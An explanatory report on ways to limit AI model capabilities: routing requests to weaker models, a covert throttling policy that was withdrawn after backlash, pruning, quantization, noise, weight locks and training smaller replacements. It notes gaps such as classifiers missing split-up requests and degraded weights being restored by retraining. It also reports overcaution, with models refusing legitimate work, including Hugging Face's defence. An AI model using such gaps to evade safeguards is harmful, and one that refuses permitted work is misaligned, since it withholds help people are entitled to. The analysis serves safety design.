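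An operator that removes its own tools and scaffolding hasn't established how capable the model will be when a customer adds better ones. Davidson and colleagues stressed that many such enhancements are cheap, so a wide range of people can add them to an existing model. They recommended a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures should start before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, to leave room for later improvements.

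### Passing requests to a weaker model

The largest deployed example of limiting a model by subject is Anthropic's June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights. Mythos 5 is available to a small number of vetted partners, such as defenders of critical software. Fable 5 is open to the public, but it sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

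Anthropic describes a two-stage screening system for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers inside the network as it runs, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. If it does, Opus 4.8 answers instead in Anthropic's own apps, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Customers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on automatic switching.

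On the tests that trigger the classifiers, Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The hand-off therefore removes only the difference between the two models, and that varies:

- On ExploitBench, which divides an attack on V8 into 16 steps, Mythos 5 completed 10.75 steps on average and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56.
- On a search for unknown flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5 got at least as far as a form of unauthorised writing to memory on 32.4% of targets, and Opus 4.8 on 18.2%.
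- On CyberGym, where the model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description, the scores were 83.8% and 78.1%.

The arrangement roughly halves the model's progress on the first test but lowers its score on the third by only about six points. An operator who wanted a weaker public model would have to choose a weaker fallback.

The fallback has since become stronger for some subjects. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology and chemistry requests now go to Claude Opus 5, while requests for offensive hacking techniques still go to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62 on its general index, both at max effort. A general index says little about biology in particular. Still, for a user of Fable 5 the switch no longer means a less capable model overall, and the protection has to come from whatever Opus 5 does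 worse in that subject or refuses to do. (Opus 5 has safeguards of its own.)

### A hidden limit on AI development

Fable 5 launched with another limit, closer to throttling in the strict sense. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, the software made Fable 5 itself less effective without telling them, instead of switching to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards.

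The original text of the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed three possible methods: modifying the user's prompt, adding steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Steering vectors are lists of numbers that push the network's internal state in a chosen direction during each pass. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and attaches them to the model, leaving its main weights unchanged. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

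*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported an immediate backlash, including from safety researchers who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Within two days Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

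The company's explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), points to a real trade-off between visible and hidden safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out where it applies, so it has to be robust, which takes time and produces more false alarms. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, but a customer who may be getting deliberately bad answers can't tell a throttled reply from an ordinary mistake, and so has reason to distrust every reply.

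Early prototypes made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning, which Anthropic noticed because the model showed signs of apparent distress. The launched version did not increase those signs. Lowering a running model's ability in one subject seems to take some care, and a crude attempt may make it malfunction instead of making it mildly worse.

### Restricting who can use an ability

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company judged that Astra was its first model for release to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) explains that a model at this level can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. Without its production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench.

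At launch, the public could use Astra to review code for security problems and fix them, but the model would refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a working exploit to demonstrate a flaw. Only a small group of testers could use its full cyber abilities, including the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to widen access gradually through a programme called Daybreak.

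Public users of Astra therefore get a refusal where users of Fable 5 get a weaker model. Refusing a request doesn't reduce what the model can do, and refusals sometimes fail. In one evaluation that Forlini reports, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because refusals can fail, OpenAI adds monitoring systems that can stop a task. A hand-off sends the flagged request to a model that is worse at the task, so a mistake by that model's safeguards does less harm.

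### Errors, divided work and stolen weights

These arrangements cost little compared with training, and an operator can adjust them for each user. Anthropic replaced its limit on AI development within days of launch. The same weights can also serve a hospital's software team and a member of the public under different rules, a flexibility that no change to the weights offers. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability late, limiting how the model is run is probably the only measure it can put in place the same week.

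These limits also affect users with legitimate work, some much more than others. Anthropic expected fewer than 5% of sessions to switch models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found switching on 2% of tasks in a test of office and professional work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, and flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three comparisons in biology and chemistry because the models refused most of the questions. Anthropic advises against using either model for professional biology research.

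Overcautious limits can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models. Those models refused to help, and Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model, as Forlini recounts.

Classifiers also have to recognise a dangerous project from the part of it they can see. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads in a conversation, including files and search results, and the company trained its cyber classifiers mostly on long tasks. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, but after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had already done some of the work. Work spread over many separate requests is harder to recognise, since each piece may be harmless by itself. Similarly, capping the tokens or attempts in each request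 doesn't limit a customer's total use unless the operator also counts each customer's use across requests.

These limits don't apply to anyone who has the weights, so a stolen copy of Fable 5 would be Mythos 5. Anthropic considered this risk for biological weapons and concluded that a sophisticated, well-funded state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

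## What happens when a trained model's weights are cut out, rounded or disturbed?

Changes to a model's weights stay in a stolen copy, unlike limits on how an operator runs the model. The crudest changes act on the whole network at once. A developer can delete individual weights, delete whole layers, round the weights to fewer bits or add random noise to them. Engineers developed the first three methods to make models cheaper to run while keeping as much ability as possible, and they have become good at it. A developer who wants a weaker model therefore has to push these methods past the point where they preserve most of its ability.

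### Deleting single weights

Pruning a weight means setting it to zero. The oldest rule is to remove the smallest weights. This works well on small image-recognition networks but badly on large language models, where a few of the numbers passing through the network are about 100 times larger than the rest. Suppose a neuron computes $y = 0.1x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ is usually around 100 and $x_2$ around 1. The first term contributes about 10 to the output and the second about 0.5. Pruning by size removes the 0.1 because it is the smaller weight, and this eliminates almost all of the output.

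Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, solved this with a method called Wanda. It runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and gives each weight the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures how large that input is across the sample. In the example, the scores are in the ratio of 10 to 0.5, so Wanda removes the 0.5.

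The method that Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, developed also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. If two inputs are nearly always equal and each has a weight of 0.5, the method can delete one weight and raise the other to 1, which hardly changes the output. The error from deleting weight $w_m$ is

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}},$$

where $H$ is a matrix that records how the inputs vary together. For two near-duplicate inputs the denominator is very large, so the error is close to zero.

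Both papers measured the damage by perplexity, which is $e^L$ for an average loss of $L$ per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. These are the results on text from Wikipedia.

| Model | Weights deleted | Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | None | – | 8.35 |
| OPT-175B | 50% | SparseGPT | 8.21 |
| OPT-175B | 50% | Smallest weights first | about 43,000 |
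| LLaMA-7B | None | – | 5.68 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50% | Wanda | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70% | Wanda | 84.5 |

SparseGPT removed half of OPT-175B's weights without making the model any worse. LLaMA-7B got somewhat worse when it lost half of its weights, and its perplexity rose more than tenfold as the share removed went from 50% to 70%.

Pruning harms larger models less. Removing half of the weights lowered LLaMA-7B's average score on seven tests from 60.0% to 54.2%, but lowered LLaMA-65B's only from 67.0% to 66.7%. The pruned 65B model still scored higher than the intact 30B model, which is about half its original size and scored 65.4%. This makes pruning less useful for throttling, because developers are most likely to want to throttle their largest models.

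Recent work has repeated these experiments on reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) found little loss on MATH-500 with 20% of the weights deleted from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, or 30% from Qwen3. With generic web text as calibration data, accuracy often collapsed when 40% to 50% of the weights were deleted, and Qwen3-1.7B scored zero at 40%. With half its weights deleted, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights scored 35.6% after calibration on web text and 66.4% after calibration on reasoning it had written itself. *OBC-Prune* (2026) tested deleting up to 90% of the weights. With three of the four kinds of calibration, the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy fell below 5% when between 60% and 70% of the weights were deleted. With the fourth, accuracy was about 6% at 70% deletion and didn't fall below 5% until 80%.

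### Deleting whole layers

A transformer layer adds something to the vector it receives, so the vector that leaves layer $\ell$ is $x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f(x^{(\ell)})$. If the addition is small, the next layer receives almost the same input without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this to choose which layers to delete. For every block of $n$ consecutive layers, they measured the angle between the vector going in and the vector coming out,

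$$d = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)} \rVert \, \lVert x^{(\ell+n)} \rVert}\right).$$

If $(10, 0)$ goes in and $(10, 1)$ comes out, the angle is about 6 degrees and $d$ is 0.03. If $(10, 10)$ comes out, the angle is 45 degrees and $d$ is 0.25. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest $d$, usually one of the deeper ones, and joined the layers on either side. They then "healed" the join with a little fine-tuning.

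Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, stayed nearly flat as the researchers deleted more layers, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came when they had deleted 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the first Qwen models. But the largest Llama 2 model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, began to fall with the first deletions.

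After healing, the pretraining loss rose slowly and smoothly, even at the point where the MMLU score collapsed to chance. A developer who adjusted a model by its loss alone could easily misjudge what it can still do.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of a model seem to depend on each other very little, which helps explain why networks tolerate losing some of them. But it also found that nearly all layers, including the deeper ones, matter to the token the model is currently producing.

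### Rounding the weights

A weight stored with $b$ bits can take $2^b$ different values, and quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are $2/(2^b - 1)$ apart.

| Bits | Possible values | Gap | A weight of 0.55 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.553 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.133 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.286 | 0.429 |
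| 2 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

In practice, the software uses a separate range for each small group of weights, often 128 per group, which keeps the errors smaller than this.

Rounding to 8 or 4 bits usually lowers accuracy by between 1% and 4%, according to *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), but there were exceptions, such as Phi-2, which lost 17% on a test of film reviews at 8 bits. Rounding lowers scores on reasoning tests more than on tests of general knowledge. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that at 4 bits, Qwen3-30B mostly lost less than four points on reasoning tests, while Qwen3-4B's score on the AIME competition already dropped sharply. At 3 bits, the gap between reasoning and general tests widened for every model.

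The drop at 2 bits can be very large, but it depends on the model's size. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested the smallest published 2-bit versions of three Qwen3 models, all rounded by about the same amount. On the MATH-500 mathematics test, the model with 1.7 billion weights scored 1.0%, the one with 8 billion 35.2% and the one with 14 billion 85.2%.

### Adding noise

Of the four methods, only random noise was proposed as a way to reduce ability. In *Neural Erosion*, Alexos, Tsai and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted to imitate dementia, but they also suggested that deliberately diminished AI could reduce the security risks of very capable systems. They added random numbers to the weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.002$, a weight of 0.020 ends up between 0.018 and 0.022 about two thirds of the time.

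The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, scored an IQ of about 114 before the researchers added any noise. Its score varied slightly at small values of $\sigma$ and fell sharply from about 0.002. The intact model solved two puzzles in one set of five number puzzles. At $\sigma \approx 0.0016$ it solved one, and at $\sigma \approx 0.0027$ it answered the whole set with 22. When asked to complete "mother is to girl" with a matching pair, the intact model chose father and boy, and the slightly noisy one chose man and boy. At $\sigma \approx 0.003$ the model just repeated the questions, and with more noise it wrote gibberish or nothing at all.

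The model therefore went from slightly impaired to useless while the noise less than doubled. Alexos and colleagues concluded that mathematical ability disappears before language, as it does in some human patients. That may be right, but an IQ test measures only a few of a model's abilities, and this model was poor at number puzzles to begin with.

A developer who uses noise to make a model less capable would have to save the noisy weights in place of the originals, because a thief could leave out noise that separate software adds as the model runs.

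### Which abilities go first

A damaged model keeps its ability to choose between given answers longest. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted a quarter of the layers from several models, then briefly retrained the models. One Llama model kept about 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests where it had to write a solution, a program or a summary.

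The researchers then deleted one layer at a time to see what was going wrong. Summaries of news articles mostly remained good, but mathematics and programming scores dropped sharply when certain layers were missing, partly because the models had lost basic skills. The researchers gave the models 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each answer, so the errors could not come from losing track in a long text. Without one of its middle layers, Llama often got even these sums wrong. Without layer 23, Qwen wrote programs with mismatched brackets.

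Another reason long reasoning is vulnerable is that a damaged model may fail to stop. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Lan and colleagues (2026) pruned several reasoning models and gave them the MATH-500 problems that the intact versions had solved, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The model below is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion weights.

| Result | 50% of weights deleted | 60% deleted |
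|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Never finished | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Nearly all the additional failures were runs that never finished, typically because the model kept repeating itself. At 60% pruning, about 41% of the unfinished runs contained the right answer in their reasoning, typically about an eighth of the way through. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens hardly improved accuracy on the harder AIME problems. At 70%, pruning had also damaged the model's ability to recognise where to stop.

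Rounding causes similar loops. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them at 2 bits, mildly in Qwen3-32B and much more strongly in Qwen3-8B. Even when a pruned model does finish, it may write more reasoning first, so pruning can make a model more expensive to run as well as less capable. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost 14 points on AIME and wrote 25% more reasoning. On GSM8K it lost only 1.9 points, but its reasoning doubled in length.

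For safety, the most important comparison is between a model's dangerous abilities and its refusals, because a model that lost its refusals before its knowledge of chemistry would be more dangerous than the original. The calibration results give some reason to worry about this. Pruning protects the abilities that the calibration text uses, and ordinary web text contains few requests that a model should refuse, so weights that matter mainly for refusing could get low scores and be removed early. The same could happen to weights for languages that are missing from the sample. This is an inference from results on mathematics, so a developer would have to test refusals separately at every level of pruning or rounding.

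### Do any of these methods work as a dial?

A useful method would lower ability gradually and predictably. These methods have little effect over much of their range, then sharply reduce ability within a narrow band of settings. Where that drop occurs is hard to predict because it depends on the size of the model, the test and the calibration data. A setting that leaves exam scores intact may still ruin a model's arithmetic. The developer could look for the right setting by trial and error, but would have to repeat the search for each new model and each ability of concern.

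Heavy pruning or rounding also makes a model fail less predictably than a smaller model trained in the usual way. The smaller model fails on harder problems but generally finishes its answers, and its users can learn roughly what it is good for. The pruned or rounded model may solve a difficult problem and then repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. This makes it unreliable for ordinary users but not safe, because someone seeking a dangerous answer can read it in the unfinished reasoning.

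Someone could also repair the model fairly easily. Nguyen and colleagues found a direction inside the network that distinguishes runs that finish from runs that loop. Adding it as a steering vector while the model ran improved stopping and accuracy in six pruned models without retraining. A good part of the ability was therefore still there to be elicited.

### How much a short retraining restores

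A recovery test also lets the attacker change the weights. Sun and colleagues retrained their pruned LLaMA-7B for three days on four graphics chips. Shrestha and colleagues retrained models with layers removed on GSM8K's practice problems, using solutions the intact models had written.

| Model and damage | Test | Intact | Damaged | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, half of the weights deleted | Average of seven tests | 60.0% | 54.2% | 58.2% |
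| Llama-3.1-8B, layers deleted | GSM8K | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, layers deleted | GSM8K | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Rounding is even easier to reverse. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 4.8% on MATH-500 after ordinary rounding to 2 bits, and 78.3% when it was trained to work with 2-bit weights. The weights still had only four possible values, so the low precision itself had not made the model so weak. *ThinkBit* did the same for the smallest Qwen3 model, which reached 73.0%, compared with 1.0% for the published 2-bit file. *Right On Q* (2026) trained a 3-bit model on its own attempts, and its average score on nine tests came within four points of full precision.

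Retraining restores the least accuracy on the hardest problems. On AIME, *ThinkBit*'s retrained 2-bit model with 1.7 billion weights scored 12.3%, compared with 41.4% at full precision. The one with 14 billion weights scored 57.7%, compared with 73.6%. These retrained models would make better throttled models than ones that have only been rounded, because they finish most of their answers but are still clearly weaker than the full-precision versions. But making them takes real training, and a thief could train them further at higher precision.

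Deleting layers does more lasting damage than the other methods. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a Llama model whose makers had removed half of its layers and then trained it on about 94 billion tokens, with the intact model as its teacher. Pruning followed by this kind of distillation is a common way to build a good small model, but this one still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K after some further fine-tuning. They caution that their experiments don't prove that full recovery is impossible. Most of the experiments used a single graphics chip, and a well-funded thief could spend far more on computing.

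### Withholding part of the weights as a key

A developer can always undo these changes by restoring a saved copy of the original model. Sending the whole original to someone else again is less convenient. In 2024, *CoreLocker*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, proposed a lock whose key is much smaller than the full model. It was intended for a company that gives away a weak version of its model and sells the missing part as the key.

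CoreLocker reverses the usual approach to pruning by removing the most important weights. In an image-recognition network, it works on filters, small grids of weights that each detect a pattern. It scores each filter by adding up the absolute values of its weights, so a filter containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.4 and −0.1 scores 2.1. (A version that needs less computation uses a scaling factor the network has already learned.) The owner then sets the highest-scoring filters to zero and stores their weights and positions as the key. Anyone with the key can put the weights back and recover the original network exactly. Neither locking nor unlocking the network requires training.

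Withholding 5% reduced every network tested to the level of guessing. Removing a random 5% did much less. One network, ResNet-164, fell from 95% to 85% accuracy on a test with ten kinds of image. Withholding less than 5% gave intermediate results, shown here for a test with 100 kinds of image.

| Share withheld | ResNet-164 | DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| 0.05% | 73.3% | 70.2% |
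| 0.2% | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| 0.5% | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| 1% | 24.4% | 19.5% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Of these methods, this one comes closest to giving the owner precise control, because accuracy declines steadily and the owner can choose a level and look up the share of weights to withhold. It also worked on a vision transformer, whose accuracy fell from 81.4% to 65.0% with 1% withheld and to 41.8% with 2%. However, all of these networks sort their inputs into fixed categories, so a lower score means only that they make more mistakes. A language model with 1% of its weights missing might break down, as the noisy Llama did, rather than write simpler programs or plan less far ahead.

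A language model probably has weights that would serve as a key. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which zeroing the few unusually large numbers inside such models severely damaged their predictions. For a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, a key made up of 5% of the weights would take up 7 gigabytes, plus the list of their positions.

Wang and colleagues also let an attacker fine-tune the locked networks on 10% of the original training images. This raised accuracy from about 10% to between 34% and 40%, still far below the original 94%. Pruning, which can defeat locks that work by corrupting weights, recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the attack was weak. Suitable text for retraining a language model is easy to get, and the attacker doesn't have to recover the missing weights, only find some that work. The tests also started from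 fully locked networks. A developer who wanted a usable but weaker model would withhold less of the network, which may make it easier to repair.

Other locks need more preparation. For some, the owner trains the network to work only on inputs scrambled with a secret key, or builds the key into special hardware. For others, the owner adds carefully chosen errors to the weights, which the key holder subtracts, but Wang and colleagues note that attackers can find such errors because the altered values stand out. All of these locks depend on the key staying secret, so the owner has to guard it as carefully as the full set of weights.

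## What does it cost to train a smaller model instead?

A developer can also keep the strong model private and train a smaller one to take its place. A thief who copies the smaller model doesn't get the larger one, and brief retraining can't restore abilities that the smaller model never learned. This requires another training run, which usually costs far less than the original. How much less depends on what the developer reuses.

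### Why the old weights don't fit

Engineers fix the number and arrangement of a network's weights before training starts. The weights form rectangular tables, called matrices, whose dimensions depend on the length of the token vectors and the number of neurons in each layer. In Nvidia's Nemotron-4 15B, the first feed-forward matrix in each layer has 6,144 × 24,576 weights, or about 151 million. The corresponding matrix in the smaller Nemotron-3 8B has 4,096 × 16,384, or about 67 million, so about 84 million of the larger matrix's weights would not fit in it.

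Copying only as many weights as fit in the smaller model wouldn't work either, because training adjusts every weight to work with the others. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 4 and then by 0.5, and another multiplies by 0.5 and then by 4. Both double the input. A network that takes its first weight from one and its second from the other multiplies the input by 16 if the first weight is 4, or by 0.25 if it is 0.5.

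Keeping the most useful neurons together with their connections works better. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, cut Nemotron-4 15B down to about 8 billion weights this way. They measured how far the smaller model's predictions were from the original's, with zero meaning identical. The cut-down model started at 6.33 and a network with random weights at 12.27. After training on 1.8 billion tokens, these distances had fallen to 0.37 and 2.34, and the perplexities were about 8 and 52. The old weights were therefore a very good starting point, but the smaller network still needed training.

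### The cost of a training run

Besides the forward pass, at about $2N$ FLOPs per token for $N$ weights, training needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Every matrix then needs two more multiplications of the same size, one to find the changes to its own weights and one to carry the calculation back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore costs about $4N$, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated the total for $D$ tokens of training text as

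$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training takes 6 FLOPs per weight per token, three times as many as running the model. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes $6 \times 70 \times 10^9 \times 1.4 \times 10^{12} = 5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. A thousand machines that each sustain $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second would need almost a week.

Training a model with 7 billion weights takes 10% as much computation on the same data. Training it on a tenth of the data takes 1% as much, or $5.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.

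The second of these is close to compute-optimal, meaning that no other combination of size and data would give a lower loss for the same computation. To find such combinations, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have. The second term shrinks as the model gets more weights and the third as it gets more data. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised putting most of any extra computation into size. The later fits suggested that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. With $D = 20N$ the cost becomes $120N^2$, so a model a tenth of the size costs a hundredth as much.

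Many developers train small models for much longer than this, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on more than 15 trillion tokens, almost 2,000 per weight. By the same estimate, this training took at least $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, more than training the 70-billion-weight model in the example would take.

A developer who wants a weaker replacement can therefore use fewer weights, less data or both, and can estimate the model's loss before paying for the training run. Developers have no comparable way to predict the effects of pruning, rounding or adding noise. But the estimate covers only loss, which can be a poor guide to what a model can do.

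### Learning from the larger model

At each position in ordinary pretraining, the text supplies a single correct next token. In distillation, the larger model, or teacher, supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the smaller model, or student, learns to match them. After "She poured the tea into the", the text might continue with "cup", while the teacher gives 60% to "cup", 20% to "mug" and 10% to "pot". The student learns something about all three words from one example. Its loss at each position is

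$$-\sum_{a} p_T(a) \log p_S(a),$$

where $p_T(a)$ and $p_S(a)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $a$.

The teacher has to run on all the training text, but it doesn't need a backward pass. With $N_S$ weights in the student and $N_T$ in the teacher, the total cost is therefore about

$$C \approx 6N_S D + 2N_T D.$$

Suppose the 70-billion-weight model is the teacher for a student with 7 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Training the student takes $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and running the teacher takes $1.4 \times 10^{22}$. The total is about 3% of the original run, and the teacher accounts for more than three quarters of it. If the developer stores the teacher's probabilities, further students can be trained on them without running the teacher again. For a very large model, even 3% can be a lot of computation. If the original run took $10^{26}$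 FLOPs, 3% would be about five times the computation used to train the 70-billion-weight model.

The same 3% would also pay for training the 7-billion-weight model from scratch on about 430 billion tokens, so distillation has to make up for using less text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when it does, using models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted the student's loss with a formula of the form

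$$L_S = L_T + g \left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $L_T$ is the teacher's loss and $D_S$ is the number of tokens used for distillation. The factor $g$ gets larger as the teacher gets better relative to the student. The teacher's size doesn't appear, because it only matters through the teacher's loss. The fitted formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%.

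Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than training from scratch if the teacher already exists, or will have other uses, and the student's compute budget isn't too large. With enough compute, ordinary training catches up, though it needs more to do so when the student is larger. A developer replacing a model that is too capable already has a teacher, so distillation is more efficient if the compute budget is modest.

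The strongest available teacher isn't always the best one. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a small student to imitate, and beyond some point the student gets worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. They also warn that a student inherits its teacher's biases even if the training text is unbiased. This matters to a developer who withholds a model because of how it behaves, since distillation could pass on the behaviour along with the ability. (Distillation can also help to make the removal of a single ability last.)

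### Cutting the model down first

A smaller model can start from a larger model's weights instead of random ones. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) pruned LLaMA2-7B to the shapes of existing models with about 3 billion and 1.4 billion weights. They attached an adjustable mask to every layer, attention head and neuron, and trained the masks and weights together until the remaining network had the required shape. Pruning took 0.4 billion tokens, after which they continued ordinary pretraining, without a teacher, on 50 billion tokens.

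Pruning had reduced the model's ability to predict general web text more than its ability to predict computer code. Xia and colleagues adjusted the data during training, adding more of whatever kind of text the model was furthest behind on. Their larger model scored slightly higher on average than OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, which was trained from scratch with 32 times the training budget.

Muralidharan and colleagues used distillation for the retraining. They ranked the neurons, attention heads and vector positions in Nemotron-4 15B by how strongly each responded to 1,024 samples of text, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. They tried 15 shapes for a model with 8 billion weights and 18 for one with 4 billion, training each on 1.8 billion tokens before choosing. They made the 4-billion-weight model by pruning the 8-billion-weight one further, still using the original as the teacher.

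In the table below, the share of the original cost follows from the formulas above and leaves out the trial runs.

| Model | Tokens for retraining | Share of original cost | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, original | – | – | 46.6% | 78.6% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 50 billion | 1% | 26.4% | 70.8% |
| Nemotron-4 15B, original | – | – | 66.6% | 84.6% |
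| Minitron 8B | 94 billion | 1% | 63.8% | 80.7% |
| Minitron 4B | 94 billion | 0.7%, after making the 8B model | 58.6% | 75.0% |

Sheared-LLaMA kept most of its common-sense ability but did little better than guessing on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. This may be partly because it was trained without a teacher model. In another experiment, Muralidharan and colleagues compared ways of making a 4-billion-weight model with equal computation. Training from scratch and pruning followed by ordinary training both left the MMLU score at the level of guessing. Pruning followed by distillation reached 37.8%, or 42.5% when they pruned in two steps.

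Minitron 8B lost only three points on MMLU and scored 51.3% on GSM8K, above the original model's 48.5%. Minitron 4B fell to 24.1% on GSM8K. Halving a model's size may therefore leave its mathematical ability intact, while halving it again removes half of the score. The researchers also found that, after retraining, models with narrower layers did better than models with some layers deleted. That may help explain why the Llama model that lost half its layers did poorly at mathematics after being retrained on a similar amount of text.

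Most of these models are pretrained but haven't had the fine-tuning needed for a product, so a developer also has to repeat some of that fine-tuning, as *Minitron-SSM* (2025) did for a pruned model with 4 billion weights.

### Several models in one set of weights

A nested model contains smaller working models that share its weights. *MatFormer* (2023) builds them into the feed-forward blocks. A block with 16,000 neurons, for example, also works with only the first 8,000, 4,000 or 2,000. Using the first $m$ neurons, it computes

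$$T_m(x) = \sigma\!\left(x\,W_1[0\!:\!m]^{\top}\right) W_2[0\!:\!m],$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the block's two matrices and $\sigma$ is the non-linear operation between them. Each training step picks one of the four sizes at random and trains only that one. The first 2,000 neurons belong to every size, so they learn to work with or without the others.

Nesting smaller models inside a larger one adds no computation to a normal training run, and *MatFormer* reports that loss improves with computation about as it does in ordinary transformers. An operator can also choose a different size for each layer, which gives hundreds of usable models in between. But the largest language model tested had 850 million weights, and the smallest model inside it still had 582 million, because the method mainly shrinks the feed-forward blocks. Google has since used this kind of nesting in Gemma 3n.

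Developers can also convert a finished model into one that contains smaller models. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) did this with a reasoning model with 12 billion weights, producing nested models with 9 and 6 billion. They ranked the original model's parts by importance, as in Minitron, and trained a small additional network to choose which parts each size should keep. They used a frozen copy of the original as the teacher for all three sizes. The conversion took 110 billion tokens and less than 1% of the original computation. They estimated that training the two smaller models from scratch would take 40 trillion tokens, and that pruning and distilling them separately would take 750 billion, including 480 billion for trial runs.

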